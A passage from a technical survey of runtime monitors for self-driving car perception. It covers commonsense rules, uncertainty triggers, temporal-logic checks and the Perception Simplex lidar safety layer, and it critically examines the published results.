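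Under one rule, the program infers a red light if there is an intersection nearby, a group of vehicles is driving straight across it, and the self-driving car isn't part of the group. Suppose rain on the camera makes the network miss a red light, while the map shows several cars crossing from one side to the other. All three conditions hold, so the program changes the light's label to red. The rule requires a group because a single car might be running a red light, while several in a row are probably not.

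Another rule infers that the light is red when the vehicle ahead has stopped. This works in an ordinary queue but fails if the vehicle has broken down at a green light.

To find hidden obstacles, the program looks for a group of vehicles that change lanes at the same place. If there is an intersection nearby, the program attributes the lane changes to it. If there is no intersection and the networks haven't reported an obstacle, the program infers that there is one. This can reveal a stopped car that a lorry hides from all of the self-driving car's cameras, which most other output checks would also miss.

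In Prolog, "there is no intersection" means that the program can't prove there is one. If the network misses an intersection, the program treats the lane changes there as unexplained and reports an obstacle that doesn't exist. The traffic-light rules take all their inputs except the state of the light from the same perception system they are correcting. If rain hides both the light and the crossing cars, the network and the rules both fail.

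### Results for traffic lights

Kimbrell and colleagues tested the system on recordings from the CARLA simulator with 100 or 200 other vehicles and bad weather that was absent from the light network's training data. The table gives the share of frames in which the system correctly determined whether a red light applied to the car. The last column, calculated from the published scores, gives the accuracy a program would have if it gave the more common answer in every frame.

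| Recording | Network alone | Network with rules | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town 1, 100 vehicles | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| Town 1, 200 vehicles | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Town 2, 100 vehicles | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Town 2, 200 vehicles | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Town 3, 100 vehicles | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Town 3, 200 vehicles | 0.26 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Town 4, 100 vehicles | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.68 |
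| Town 4, 200 vehicles | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The 0.85 for Town 1 with 100 vehicles is probably a misprint for 0.95. *Commonsense Reasoning-Aided Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Kimbrell, 2025) gives 0.95 for what appears to be the same recording. The other scores are identical in both papers and are consistent only with 0.95.

The rules helped in every recording, but the network had a lot of room to improve because on its own it found only 5 to 41% of the frames with a red light. In Town 4 with 100 vehicles, about 68% of frames had a red light, so a program that always reported red would have been right far more often than the network with its rules. Large gains over a failing network therefore don't make a system reliable. With the rules, the network clearly beat a constant answer in three of the eight recordings.

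The rules also caused more false alarms. The published scores for Town 3 with 100 vehicles imply that the network alone wrongly reported a red light in about 13% of the frames without one. With the rules, this rose to about 56%.

Kimbrell reports that in Town 1 with 200 vehicles, the rules alone were right every time, while the complete system was right in only 84% of frames. The researchers scored the rules alone only on frames where they could apply, which required an intersection and at least one group movement. They also left out the first few frames after a light turned from red to green, because new group movements take time to form, but a car has to decide what to do in those frames too.

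When the network and the rules disagreed, the rules always overrode the network, even though the rules are less reliable when the network has a clear view of the light and the traffic is behaving oddly. If the rules can also change a label from red to green, they can cause the most dangerous error. It would be safer to let them change green to red but never the reverse, just as a location prior is safest when it only makes the car more careful. Kimbrell and colleagues mention other ways future systems could respond to a disagreement, such as issuing a warning with an explanation or having the perception system look at the area again.

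### Obstacles in every frame

In the test with stopped vehicles, the network alone detected the obstruction in 23 to 93% of frames, depending on how much of it the traffic hid. Adding the rules raised this to 100% in all four recordings.

But every frame contained an obstruction, and every recording contained a group lane change, so a program that always reported an obstacle would also have scored 100%. These recordings can't show how often the rule reports an obstacle on a clear road, which determines whether a car could use it.

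Suppose, for example, that one in every 1,000 stretches of road has a hidden obstacle. Two or more cars change lanes at the same place in 90% of the stretches with an obstacle and in 5% of the others, perhaps to take an exit or pass a slow lorry. The lane changes then raise the odds of an obstacle by a factor of 18, from 1:999 to 18:999, which is still a probability of less than 2%. The car would get about 55 false alarms for each correct one. That might justify easing off the accelerator but not emergency braking.

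Simulated drivers also make the rules look more reliable than they would be in real traffic. CARLA's cars normally stop at red lights and keep to their lanes, whereas real drivers run red lights, double-park and change lanes for no visible reason. When a traffic light breaks down, drivers may take turns, so a group of cars crossing from the side no longer means that the self-driving car's light is red.

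Kimbrell and colleagues list imperfect logic as a limitation of their experiment. Its accuracy was around 95% but fell as low as 70%. The obstacle test also needed dense traffic, because an empty road has no group movements to learn from. They plan to write rules for many more kinds of error and test them on real recordings. They still conclude that their research "proves" that rules on top of perception can reach 100% accuracy. The results don't support that conclusion, because the complete system scored perfectly only on recordings with an obstacle in every frame.

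### Uncertainty as a trigger for the rules

A system can apply the rules only when the network is uncertain instead of applying them to every frame. Kimbrell and colleagues tried this with evidential deep learning, in which a network outputs an amount of evidence for each class instead of just a probability.

A traffic light has two classes, red and not red. The method adds 1 to the evidence for each class and sums the two results to get S. The probability of red is the result for red divided by S. The number of classes divided by S measures how unfamiliar the image is.

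| Evidence for red | Evidence for not red | Probability of red | Unfamiliarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.1 |
| 9 | 9 | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.0 |

In the second row, the image resembles the training data but is ambiguous, which researchers call aleatoric uncertainty. In the third row, the network has no relevant training data, which they call epistemic uncertainty. An ordinary network would output 0.50 in both cases.

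Kimbrell and colleagues used aleatoric uncertainty as the trigger for applying the traffic-light rules, after adding noise to the traffic-light network. Accuracy rose in all four recordings, including from 0.64 to 0.96 in Town 1 and from 0.62 to 0.84 in Town 3. Uncertainty was often higher on frames the network got wrong, so the trigger tended to apply the rules where they could help. The recordings again provided little evidence about false alarms. In Town 5, where accuracy rose from 0.79 to 0.94, about 98% of the frames had a red light.

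The researchers set the trigger at a percentage of the average uncertainty over the whole recording. A car can't calculate that average while driving, because it includes the network's uncertainty later in the drive. It would need a threshold from earlier drives, which might not suit the day's weather.

For obstacles, Kimbrell and colleagues triggered the rules when epistemic uncertainty passed a fixed threshold. They tested this with animals on the road, which were absent from the network's training data and which it never detected on its own. With the rules, the system detected the animal in 29% of the frames with one ahead in Town 3 and 33% in Town 4, without any false alarms. These percentages rest on very few cases, since the published scores fit recordings of about 100 frames each, with an animal ahead in only six or seven and detected in two. Overall accuracy rose from 0.93 to 0.95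 in Town 3 and from 0.94 to 0.96 in Town 4, but these figures mainly reflect how rare the animals were. They attribute the missed animals to the uncertainty estimates, which didn't always trigger the rules.

Such estimates can wrongly flag familiar parts of a scene as unfamiliar. *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification for Bird's Eye View Segmentation* (Yu, Yang et al., 2024) compared five ways of measuring uncertainty in networks that draw a top-down map of the road. It found that the networks often become uncertain about familiar things next to an unfamiliar object, such as the road around an animal. The paper's own training method, a refinement of evidential learning, detected unfamiliar objects 4.8% better on average than the next best method.

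Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* Epistemic uncertainty represents a lack of knowledge, so it should disappear as the training data grow without limit, but they prove that in a wide class of evidential methods it doesn't. They conclude that these methods can detect unfamiliar inputs even though their uncertainty estimates are poor. That may be enough to spot an animal, but engineers have to find a safe threshold by testing, because the uncertainty value has no fixed meaning from which to derive one.

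A trigger also adds a way for the system to fail. If the network labels a red light green with low uncertainty, the rules never run, even when a stream of cars is crossing ahead. Applying the rules to every frame avoids this failure but takes more computing. Kimbrell and colleagues report that the rules ran on far fewer frames with the trigger, but not how much time this saved.

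## Monitoring whether detections stay consistent over time

A car on the road has no human labels to test its detections against, but it can compare detections across frames. A real pedestrian doesn't vanish for a tenth of a second, jump three metres sideways between two frames, or keep changing class as the woman in Tempe did in Uber's software. If an object list shows any of these, it contains an error, whatever is actually on the road. A program can check for such contradictions with very little knowledge of traffic, but it will miss an error that stays the same in every frame.

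### Model assertions

Programmers often put assertions in their code, short tests that raise an alarm when a value is impossible, such as a negative age. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea to neural networks. A model assertion is a function that takes a network's recent inputs and outputs and returns a number, which is zero if no error is suspected and higher for more serious suspected errors.

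Researchers wrote four assertions for traffic, each under 60 lines of code. To measure how often the alarms were right, they checked 50 randomly chosen alarms from each assertion by hand.

| Assertion | Raises an alarm when | Alarms with a real detector error |
|---|---|---|
| Flicker | An object disappears and soon returns | 96% |
| Appear | An object is present only very briefly | 88% |
| Multibox | Three vehicle boxes overlap heavily | 100% |
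| Agree | The lidar and camera boxes don't match | 98% |

The other flicker and appear alarms came from mistakes in linking boxes between frames, so something was wrong in those cases too.

The agree assertion ran on nuScenes driving recordings. It projects the lidar detector's three-dimensional boxes onto the camera image and checks whether they overlap the camera detector's boxes. An alarm shows that at least one of the two detectors is wrong, but not which one. Kang and colleagues tested the flicker and appear assertions only on night-time video of a street, because the nuScenes data had just two frames a second and a car could vanish and return between frames undetected.

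Assertions can find errors that a check on the network's uncertainty would miss. On the street video, some of the errors they caught had confidence scores in the top 6% of all boxes.

The high percentages show that the alarms were usually right, not that the assertions found most errors. Kang and colleagues measured the share of errors found in only one setting, which was human labelling. A labelling company drew 469 boxes on frames from the street video and gave 32 of them the wrong class. An assertion that compared each object's labels across frames caught four of the 32. If a labeller or a detector calls the same van a car in every frame, the labels are consistent and the assertion finds nothing.

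### A rule written in temporal logic

Rules about time quickly become ambiguous in ordinary language. "An object must not disappear" could refer to the next frame or the next minute. Temporal logic avoids this by adding operators for time to ordinary ones such as "and" (∧) and "if … then" (→). For any statements p and q:

- ○p ("next") means that p holds in the next frame.
- □p ("always") means that p holds now and in every later frame.
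- ◇p ("eventually") means that p holds now or in some later frame.
- p U q ("until") means that q holds now or later, and p holds in every frame before that.

An operator can also have a time window. For example, ◇[1,3] p means that p holds at least once in the next three frames.

Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *PerceMon*, present a tool that checks such rules while a perception system is running. One of their rules, turned round here to look forward in time, is that an object detected with high confidence away from the image edge must still be there in the next frame. As a formula, this is

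□ ∀x [(score(x) > 0.8 ∧ inside(x)) → ○(score(x) > 0.7)]

The symbol ∀x means "for every object x", and inside(x) means the object's box is clear of the image edge. The table applies the formula to an invented pedestrian in six frames.

| Frame | Score | Clear of the edge? | Requirement for the next frame | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | Yes | Score above 0.7 | Holds (0.85) |
| 2 | 0.85 | Yes | Score above 0.7 | Broken (no detection) |
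| 3 | No detection | – | None | Holds |
| 4 | 0.75 | Yes | None, because the score is too low | Holds |
| 5 | 0.88 | No | None, because the box is at the edge | Holds |
| 6 | No detection | – | None | Holds |

An "if … then" statement is false only when its condition is true and its conclusion is false, as in frame 2. "Always" requires the statement to hold in every frame, so the whole formula is false. The monitor can raise the alarm when frame 3 arrives. The condition about the edge prevents an alarm when the pedestrian leaves the picture after frame 5.

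Replacing ○ with ◇[1,3] makes the rule more tolerant. The score of 0.75 in frame 4 then satisfies the requirement from frame 2, so the gap does not trigger an alarm. But the alarm also comes later when an object really is lost. At ten frames a second, the monitor has to wait 0.3 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about four metres.

The original PerceMon rule instead requires an object with a score above 0.8 now to have had a score above 0.7 in the previous frame. This needs no waiting, but it raises an alarm only when an object returns with high confidence, so it never raises one if the detector loses someone for good. It would also miss the gap in the example, because the pedestrian's score is too low in frame 4 and the box is at the edge in frame 5.

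### Rules about objects and their boxes

Engineers have long used signal temporal logic to test a fixed set of measurements, such as a car's speed and its distance from the lane markings. But the number of objects changes between camera frames, and a rule may need to compare an object's current and earlier positions. In *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022) developed Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic for such rules. A formula in this logic can cover every object in a frame, refer to an object in an earlier frame, and measure how much two bounding boxes overlap.

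One rule gives the system one second to classify a new object and forbids any change of class after that. In a test on six frames from KITTI, a set of driving recordings, one tracked object was labeled cyclist, cyclist, pedestrian, cyclist, pedestrian and cyclist within only 0.2 seconds. The published box positions suggest two different faults. In the third frame, a box of roughly the same size and position got a new label. In the fifth, the object's identity number moved from a box 212 pixels wide to one 107 pixels wide, which closely matches a separate pedestrian box from the frame before. The rule catches both faults, but an engineer has to check the boxes to tell whether the detector or the tracking caused the alarm.

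If the rule is too strict, Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest relaxing it to require the right class in at least four of five frames. This sequence would still fail, because no class appears more than three times in any five consecutive frames.

Real objects also disappear when something passes in front of them, so another rule lets a confidently detected object disappear somewhere other than the image edge only if its box overlaps that of another object, which may be hiding it. Hekmatnejad and colleagues used this rule to test human labels in KITTI and found inconsistent "largely occluded" labels in 17 of 21 recordings. In one recording of 390 images, the check took less than two seconds and found three such labels.

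This exception is both too narrow and too broad for checking a live detector. A hedge can hide a pedestrian, but most detectors don't report hedges, so the rule would cause a false alarm. And when a pedestrian walks in front of a parked car, the two boxes overlap although nothing is hiding the pedestrian. If the detector then loses the pedestrian, the rule raises no alarm. Adding distance to the rule would fix the second problem, since a car cannot hide someone in front of it.

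Rules against impossible jumps need similar care. PerceMon has a rule that at least 30% of an object's box must overlap its box in the previous frame, so a box that only moves sideways can shift by up to 70% of its width. That is ample for a pedestrian in front of a car driving straight. But if the car turns at 20 degrees a second and records ten frames a second, the view shifts by two degrees per frame, while a half-metre-wide pedestrian 30 metres away fills only about one degree. The boxes then don't overlap, so the monitor raises a false alarm about a steady detection. Measuring movement in metres on the road, after correcting for the car's own motion, avoids this.

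Even a rule that is almost always right can cause many false alarms, because the monitor applies it so often. With 20 objects and ten frames a second, the monitor makes 720,000 checks an hour. If one check in 100,000 gives a false alarm, the monitor raises about seven false alarms an hour.

Computing time is a smaller problem for simple rules. Balakrishnan and colleagues ran PerceMon in the CARLA simulator with the YOLO detector and a tracker, in scenes such as a cyclist crossing a badly lit road. Checking a frame took about 7 microseconds with two objects and 0.5 to 0.6 milliseconds with ten. Computing time grows exponentially with the number of objects a single rule compares, since a rule about three objects has to test every group of three. The researchers reported PerceMon's speed but not how many detection errors it found or false alarms it raised.

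### Objects that never get a box

Some rules can reveal a missed detection afterwards. Hekmatnejad and colleagues describe a scene from nuScenes in which a car ahead has no label in one frame, because it has no lidar points, but appears in the next. Under their rule, a car approaching in the drivable area ahead must have been present in the previous frame and farther away. The labels break this rule, which exposes the earlier miss. On the road, the same rule would also raise an alarm when a car pulls out from behind a building.

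The rule cannot catch a car that the detector never reports, because its condition, "if there is a car", is false in every frame and so the rule is never violated. The same is true of every rule above that starts from a detected object. Only a second source, such as the other sensor in the agree assertion, can expose the miss.

### Rules without an object list

These rules also need a list of objects, which some end-to-end systems don't produce. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, write rules about embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained network computes from an image, so that similar scenes get similar numbers. An engineer supplies reference images of a situation, and the monitor treats the situation as present when the current embedding is close enough to that of a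 reference image. The temporal operators work as before.

In one example, a rule requires a robot's gripper to stay empty. The distances from four successive images to the nearest reference image of an empty gripper are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. Only the fourth exceeds the threshold of 0.409, so "always empty" is false. The steady rise toward the threshold could also have served as an early warning.

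The threshold has no natural value, so it has to come from examples with known answers. Conformal prediction is one option, and it limits how often the monitor misses the situation. Suppose an engineer has 99 example runs and accepts a 10% miss rate. The engineer records, for each run, the largest distance at which the situation was really present. The engineer then sorts the 99 values and uses the 90th smallest as the threshold. In a new run under the same conditions, there is at least a 90% chance that every such distance stays within the threshold.

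Kapoor and colleagues first tested the method on 100 simulated drives of a simple vehicle in a small two-dimensional world. The conformal threshold raised the share of goal arrivals detected to 93%, from 83% with a threshold that balanced misses and false alarms, but lowered the share of detections that were correct from 87% to 79%. On five recordings of real robot arms, the monitor scored 0.81 on F1, a measure that combines these two shares, while a model that answers questions about images scored 0.39.

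They did not test it on road traffic, and they note that it works only when the network gives different situations clearly different embeddings. If the network gives an empty dark road and a dark road with a pedestrian almost the same embedding, no threshold can separate them. A driving system that uses the same embeddings would probably miss the pedestrian too, a common-cause failure.

### Monitors for changing rules

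A monitor trained for one rule may need retraining when engineers change the rule. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors that avoid this retraining. A network uses images to estimate basic quantities, such as the clearance ahead, where a positive value means safe. The monitor then subtracts an error margin, again set by conformal prediction. If the result is still positive, the monitor certifies the moment as safe. Otherwise, it reports "uncertain".

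The monitor combines conditions by taking the lowest value for "and" and the highest for "or". For "always during the last second", it takes the lowest value in that second. If none of the input values is too high, the combined value isn't either, so one set of margins covers every rule made from the same parts.

Hoxha and colleagues compared two designs. The first estimates the current quantities at each step and stores them, so its margin must cover the worst error in the time window. The second directly estimates the lowest or highest value over the window. This is harder to learn, but the margin only has to cover the error in that one estimate. In a simulated pedestrian crossing with a window of 16 steps, the first design needed a margin of 2.25 and the second only 0.56.

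They also tested both designs on 567 traffic scenes from Waymo's recordings. One rule, about clearance ahead over the last 0.4 seconds, was true throughout. The first design certified it at 91% of moments and the second at 97%. The input was a simple overhead picture drawn from road users' recorded positions, so the test didn't include the mistakes a detector makes with camera images.

The results also show that a monitor can meet its guarantee while certifying many unsafe moments as safe. One safety rule in the Waymo test held 96% of the time. The second design certified 85% of all moments as safe, and 98.5% of those certificates were correct, but it also certified 32% of the moments when the rule was broken. This is possible because the 90% guarantee applies to a randomly chosen moment, and most moments are safe. Hoxha and colleagues also calculated margins for a stronger guarantee that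 covers every moment of a scene. These margins removed the false certificates but reduced the certified share from 85% to 52%.

### Two hours on public roads with SENTIL

Monitors also have to run fast enough for use on a real car. *SENTIL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) reports a 120-minute, 87-kilometre drive on city streets and highways with a self-driving vehicle. The monitor ran on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small computer that costs about $55, and checked 60 rules 85 times a second. Each round of checks had to finish within 11.76 milliseconds, and the slowest of the 612,000 rounds took 11.09 milliseconds.

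Most of the rules Quansah and Bonnah describe concern how the car drives, such as its lane position, following distance and acceleration, rather than whether its detections are consistent. The monitor reported 23 violations, including three in dense merging traffic where the estimated chance of avoiding a collision fell too low. Quansah and Bonnah don't report how many of the 23 were real problems or how many problems the monitor missed. The drive shows that cheap hardware can check many rules in time, but it doesn't show that the alarms are reliable.

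SENTIL can also test rules about probability, such as one requiring a 99% chance of no collision in the next ten seconds. It generates many versions of a sensor reading, with errors like those the sensor has made before, and counts how often the rule holds. Estimating the true probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes at most about 18,400 versions, from the formula ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. These versions only vary what the sensors and the perception system have reported, so a pedestrian the detector missed is absent from all of them.

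### Responding to an alarm

In a simulated drive with SENTIL, the car was well within its lane at a crowded intersection, but its estimated chance of avoiding a collision had dropped to 94%, below the required 99%. An alarm led the car to slow down and leave more room at the side, which brought the estimate back above 99% within 1.8 seconds.

Kang and colleagues mention shutting down the autopilot as a more drastic response. That is safe only if a driver is ready to take over or the car has another way to stop safely. They tested the assertions on recordings and had not thoroughly tested them in real time.

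The car can respond to inconsistent detections without immediately determining which one is correct. If an object disappears from the detections, the tracker can keep its last known track until the sensors show that the place is empty. If an object's label keeps changing, the car can plan for every recent class, such as both a cyclist and a pedestrian.

Deleting the doubtful object is riskier, because inconsistency alone doesn't show whether the object is real. If a detector reports a pedestrian in five of ten frames, it may have missed a real person in the other five, or the five detections may be false.

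Developers can correct such errors more reliably after the drive, because a recording contains the frames that came later. If the detector misses a car in one frame, a program can fill in the missing box from the frames before and after it. Kang and colleagues used automatic corrections like these to retrain the detector for their street video on 1,000 frames, three quarters of which had triggered the flicker assertion. Its mean average precision rose from 34.4 to 49.9 without new human labels. For nuScenes, they filled in camera boxes from the lidar detections, which raised the camera detector's score from 10.6 to 14.1.

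## Perception Simplex: a simple obstacle check that can be verified

A monitor that compares detections over time cannot find a person whom the detector never reports. Perception Simplex, a design from a group led by researchers at the University of Illinois, looks for such misses with a separate program that searches the lidar points for anything solid in the car's path. If the program finds an object that the car could hit and the learned detector has not reported it, the car brakes. The program is simple enough for its designers to prove which objects it will find and from how far away. The proof covers only objects above a certain height, in air clear enough for the lidar, and the guarantee of avoiding a collision covers only those objects that are not moving towards the car.

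### The Simplex architecture

The idea comes from control engineering. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, wanted factories to be able to replace control software while the plant was running, even if the new software had bugs. The usual protection against failures was to run the same program on several computers and use the majority's output. But copies of a program share its design errors. Voting also makes upgrades difficult. If engineers upgrade one of three computers, the other two outvote it, and if they upgrade two, the new version controls the plant even if it has a bug.

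Sha and colleagues instead combined programs that work differently but meet the same safety requirements. They compare this to an airliner's pressurised cabin and oxygen masks, which work very differently but both give passengers enough oxygen.

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a Simplex system as having three parts. A high-performance controller normally runs the system, and it may be a neural network with no guarantee of safety. A safe controller is much simpler and often only stops the system. A monitor decides which of the two is in control. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the arrangement to a driving instructor's car, which has a second steering wheel and set of brakes.

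The hard part is deciding when to switch. If the monitor waits until the system is unsafe, the safe controller may be unable to recover. For example, a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) whose safe controller can brake at 7.5 m/s² needs 15 metres to stop, so the monitor must hand over control before the obstacle is within 15 metres. Uber's system in Tempe was designed to wait one second without allowing for stopping distance, and by the end of that second the car could not have stopped in time.

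Sha and colleagues demonstrated their system on an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless a motor keeps moving its base. They invited audience members to insert bugs into the control program while it ran, and report that the bugs could not degrade the control. Nesti and colleagues used the same arrangement to protect a pendulum and a small rover from neural network errors.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) points out that the safe controller can also be difficult to build, because engineers have to prove that it is safe. Unlike an aircraft in flight, a road car can usually stop, so braking is the natural choice, although a sudden stop in fast traffic can be dangerous.

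### Finding obstacles without naming them

Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Perception Simplex*, applied this idea to missed obstacles. Their mission layer is ordinary self-driving software with learned detectors, in this case Apollo 5.0 from the Chinese company Baidu. Their safety layer has its own obstacle detector, which contains no neural network. Whenever either layer updates its list of objects, the safety layer goes through the obstacles it has found:

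1. It checks whether the mission layer has reported something at the same place. If so, it moves on to the next obstacle.
2. If not, it works out where the obstacle could be while the car is stopping, given the obstacle's position, speed and greatest possible acceleration.
3. If the obstacle could be on the car's planned path in that time, the safety layer overrides the mission layer and brakes.

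The safety layer does not classify obstacles, so it avoids the labeling errors that can make rules about pedestrians or traffic lights give wrong results. Bansal and colleagues argue that the car needs to know which parts of the road are occupied, but not by what, because it avoids a collision if it stays outside the combined area of all the obstacles.

For each obstacle, the safety layer needs only the distance to the nearest point and a line on the road that the car can't cross without hitting the obstacle. The car brakes early if the layer underestimates the distance, but may brake too late if the layer overestimates it, so the proof needs a firm limit on overestimates. The layer also doesn't need to detect a car hidden behind a wall as long as it detects the wall.

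Bansal and colleagues accept that a car needs to classify objects to predict their movements and plan complex manoeuvres. The safety layer doesn't classify objects, so it can't tell an empty cardboard box from a concrete block and brakes for both.

The Perception Simplex paper focuses on missed obstacles because of four fatal crashes with public investigation reports. In three, driver-assistance systems failed to detect a lorry, a roadside crash cushion and a semi-trailer, respectively. The fourth was the Tempe crash, where, according to the paper, changing classifications led the software to ignore the pedestrian's existence. But Uber's software did keep Elaine Herzberg on its list of objects, so Perception Simplex would have found her at the same location in both lists, moved on in step 1, and probably not braked.

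### How the algorithm separates obstacles from the road

The safety layer uses Depth Clustering, an existing algorithm that groups lidar points by their geometry. A typical rotating lidar has a vertical stack of lasers, each at a slightly different angle, so it records a column of points at every position in its rotation. The algorithm starts with the lowest point, which it treats as road, and works upwards, calculating the slope between each point and the one below it. If the slope changes by more than a threshold, which Bansal and colleagues set at 10 degrees, the algorithm classifies the new point and all the points above it in that column as part of an obstacle.

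In an invented example, the lidar is 2 metres above a flat road. One beam drops 10 centimetres for every metre it travels, so it hits the road 20 metres ahead. The next beam up drops 9 centimetres per metre, and the one above that drops 8. A large box stands 21 metres ahead.

- The second beam has dropped 1.89 metres when it reaches the box, so it hits the box 11 centimetres above the road. From the first point to the second, the surface seems to rise 11 centimetres over 1 metre, a slope of about 6 degrees. This is below the threshold, so the algorithm still treats the second point as road.
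- The third beam hits the box 32 centimetres above the road, directly above the second point. The slope is now 90 degrees, a change of about 84 degrees, so the algorithm detects an obstacle.

If the box were only 20 centimetres high, the third beam would pass over it. The algorithm would then have only one point on the box, so it would treat that point as road and miss the box.

The example also shows the core of the proof. When two beams hit a vertical surface, the slope changes first from 0 degrees to some angle α, and then from α to 90 degrees. The two changes add up to 90 degrees, so at least one is 45 degrees or more, far above the threshold. The check therefore always detects an obstacle tall enough for two beams to hit. If only one beam hits the obstacle, detection depends on how far in front of it the last road point lies.

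Beams spread out with distance, so the minimum height grows. In the example, neighbouring beams are 21 centimetres apart at 21 metres and 50 centimetres apart at 50 metres. Two beams are certain to hit a vertical obstacle standing on the road if it is at least twice as tall as the gap between beams, so it needs to be 42 centimetres tall at 21 metres and 1 metre tall at 50 metres.

### The conditions for guaranteed detection

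In *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, an earlier paper by the same group, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) worked out the minimum height for real sensors. They extended the proof to sloping obstacles, objects that start above the ground (such as the body of a car), hills and small errors in the measured distance. For the 64-beam lidar in Waymo's public recordings, the minimum height stayed below half a metre throughout the sensor's 75-metre range.

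The guarantee also requires every beam that hits something solid within range to return a strong enough signal, which may not happen with very absorbent, reflective or transparent surfaces. At least one beam must also hit the road in front of the obstacle, because the algorithm needs a road point to start from. For Waymo's main lidar, the nearest road point is 6.7 metres away, so other sensors lower on the car have to cover the space closer to the car.

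Third, the obstacle must be wide enough for a column of beams to hit it. Waymo's columns are 0.136 degrees apart, which is about 18 centimetres at 75 metres, so this is rarely a problem. But the simulated lidar in the group's later tests had columns one degree apart. With that sensor, the beams are certain to hit a pedestrian half a metre wide only within about 29 metres.

The proof also covers only the step that separates obstacles from the road. The program in the car then groups the points into objects and filters out noise to reduce false alarms. Bansal and colleagues left verifying these later steps to future work, so the proof doesn't rule out a filter deleting a real obstacle.

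### From detection range to a safe speed

If the safety layer is certain to find an obstacle at a known distance, the car is safe as long as it can stop within that distance. Let D be the distance left after subtracting a safety margin, L the delay before braking starts and a the deceleration. A car at speed v travels vL during the delay and v²/2a while braking, so the highest safe speed satisfies

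D = vL + v²/2a

The solution is

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

In the simulator, the obstacle was the back of a saloon car, 0.75 metres high. Bansal and colleagues assumed a deceleration of 7.5 m/s², a delay of 0.01 seconds and a margin of 0.1 metres, and calculated a safe speed of 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h. These figures imply that the safety layer was certain to detect the car only within about 21 metres, although the lidar had a range of 100 metres. The simulated lidar had half as many beams as Waymo's and spread them over twice the angle.

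The delay of 0.01 seconds is optimistic. In the group's measurements, the safety layer sometimes took nearly 0.05 seconds to calculate its response. A lidar rotating ten times a second may also take 0.1 seconds to scan an obstacle, and the brakes need a few tenths of a second to reach full force. The table shows the effects of a half-second total delay and of other conditions.

| Conditions | Deceleration | Delay | Distance available | Highest safe speed |
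|---|---|---|---|---|
| The simulator's assumptions | 7.5 m/s² | 0.01 s | 21 m | 64 km/h |
| Longer delay | 7.5 m/s² | 0.5 s | 21 m | 52 km/h |
| Longer delay, wet road | 4 m/s² | 0.5 s | 21 m | 40 km/h |
| Longer delay, better lidar | 7.5 m/s² | 0.5 s | 75 m | 108 km/h |

A car in the second row that drives at 60 km/h instead of 52 covers 8.3 metres during the delay and needs another 18.5 metres to stop, almost 27 metres in total. With only 21 metres available, it hits the obstacle at about 34 km/h. The guarantee no longer holds, but braking has still removed most of the car's kinetic energy.

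An engineer can use the formula to calculate how fast a car could safely drive with a better sensor or stronger brakes. The safe speed also depends on the height of the lowest obstacle that the car must detect, which regulators would have to decide. Bansal and colleagues assume that a safety standard sets this height.

### Tests on recordings and in a simulator

Bansal and colleagues first ran the obstacle detector on 16 scenes from Waymo's recordings, all in clear weather. The scenes contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that the car could have hit, and an automatic comparison counted 7,402 of them as detected. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that none was a real miss. In 153 cases the human-drawn box was larger than the object or in the wrong place, and in 10 the detector had split one vehicle into two boxes.

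This supports the proof, but the researchers judged the doubtful cases themselves, and many of the 7,565 were the same objects in successive frames. They also didn't report how many false alarms there were. Because the test accepted obstacles reported as closer than they were, a program that always reported a wall just in front of the car would also have had no misses.

In the simulator test, a stationary vehicle stood in the car's lane. The car started 10 to 100 metres away at speeds from 5 to 40 m/s, and the researchers ran each combination ten times in each of three versions, 2,400 runs in total. In one version, Apollo drove without the safety layer and without added faults. In another, the researchers deleted the obstacle from Apollo's detections before the safety layer received them. In the third, the car braked from the first moment, which showed the best result braking could achieve.

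At starting speeds below 17.71 m/s, the safety layer with the deleted obstacle did as well as braking from the first moment. At higher speeds it had more collisions, as the theory predicts. The car still stopped in time in some of these runs, partly because false alarms made it brake before the safety layer found the real obstacle.

These runs don't show how often the car would have crashed with the same fault and no safety layer. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Synergistic Simplex*, using the CARLA simulator and the driving model TransFuser++. They recorded the model's steering and braking on an empty road, then replayed these commands with an obstacle in the lane, so the car drove as if it hadn't seen the obstacle. The car crashed in all ten runs without a safety layer and in none with Perception Simplex. Ten runs of nearly the same scene are weak evidence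 for how the design would perform in other situations, so confidence in it has to come mainly from the proof.

In the Apollo tests, the safety layer's obstacle detection was also faster than the mission layer's main detection step. It took an average of 7 milliseconds and a maximum of 38, compared with 69 and 129 for the mission layer's step.

### Needless stops, and a design to reduce them

*Perception Simplex* does not report a false alarm rate. In its one test of normal driving, the car set off slowly towards a vehicle in the next lane, and the safety layer caused some extra braking but little loss of speed.

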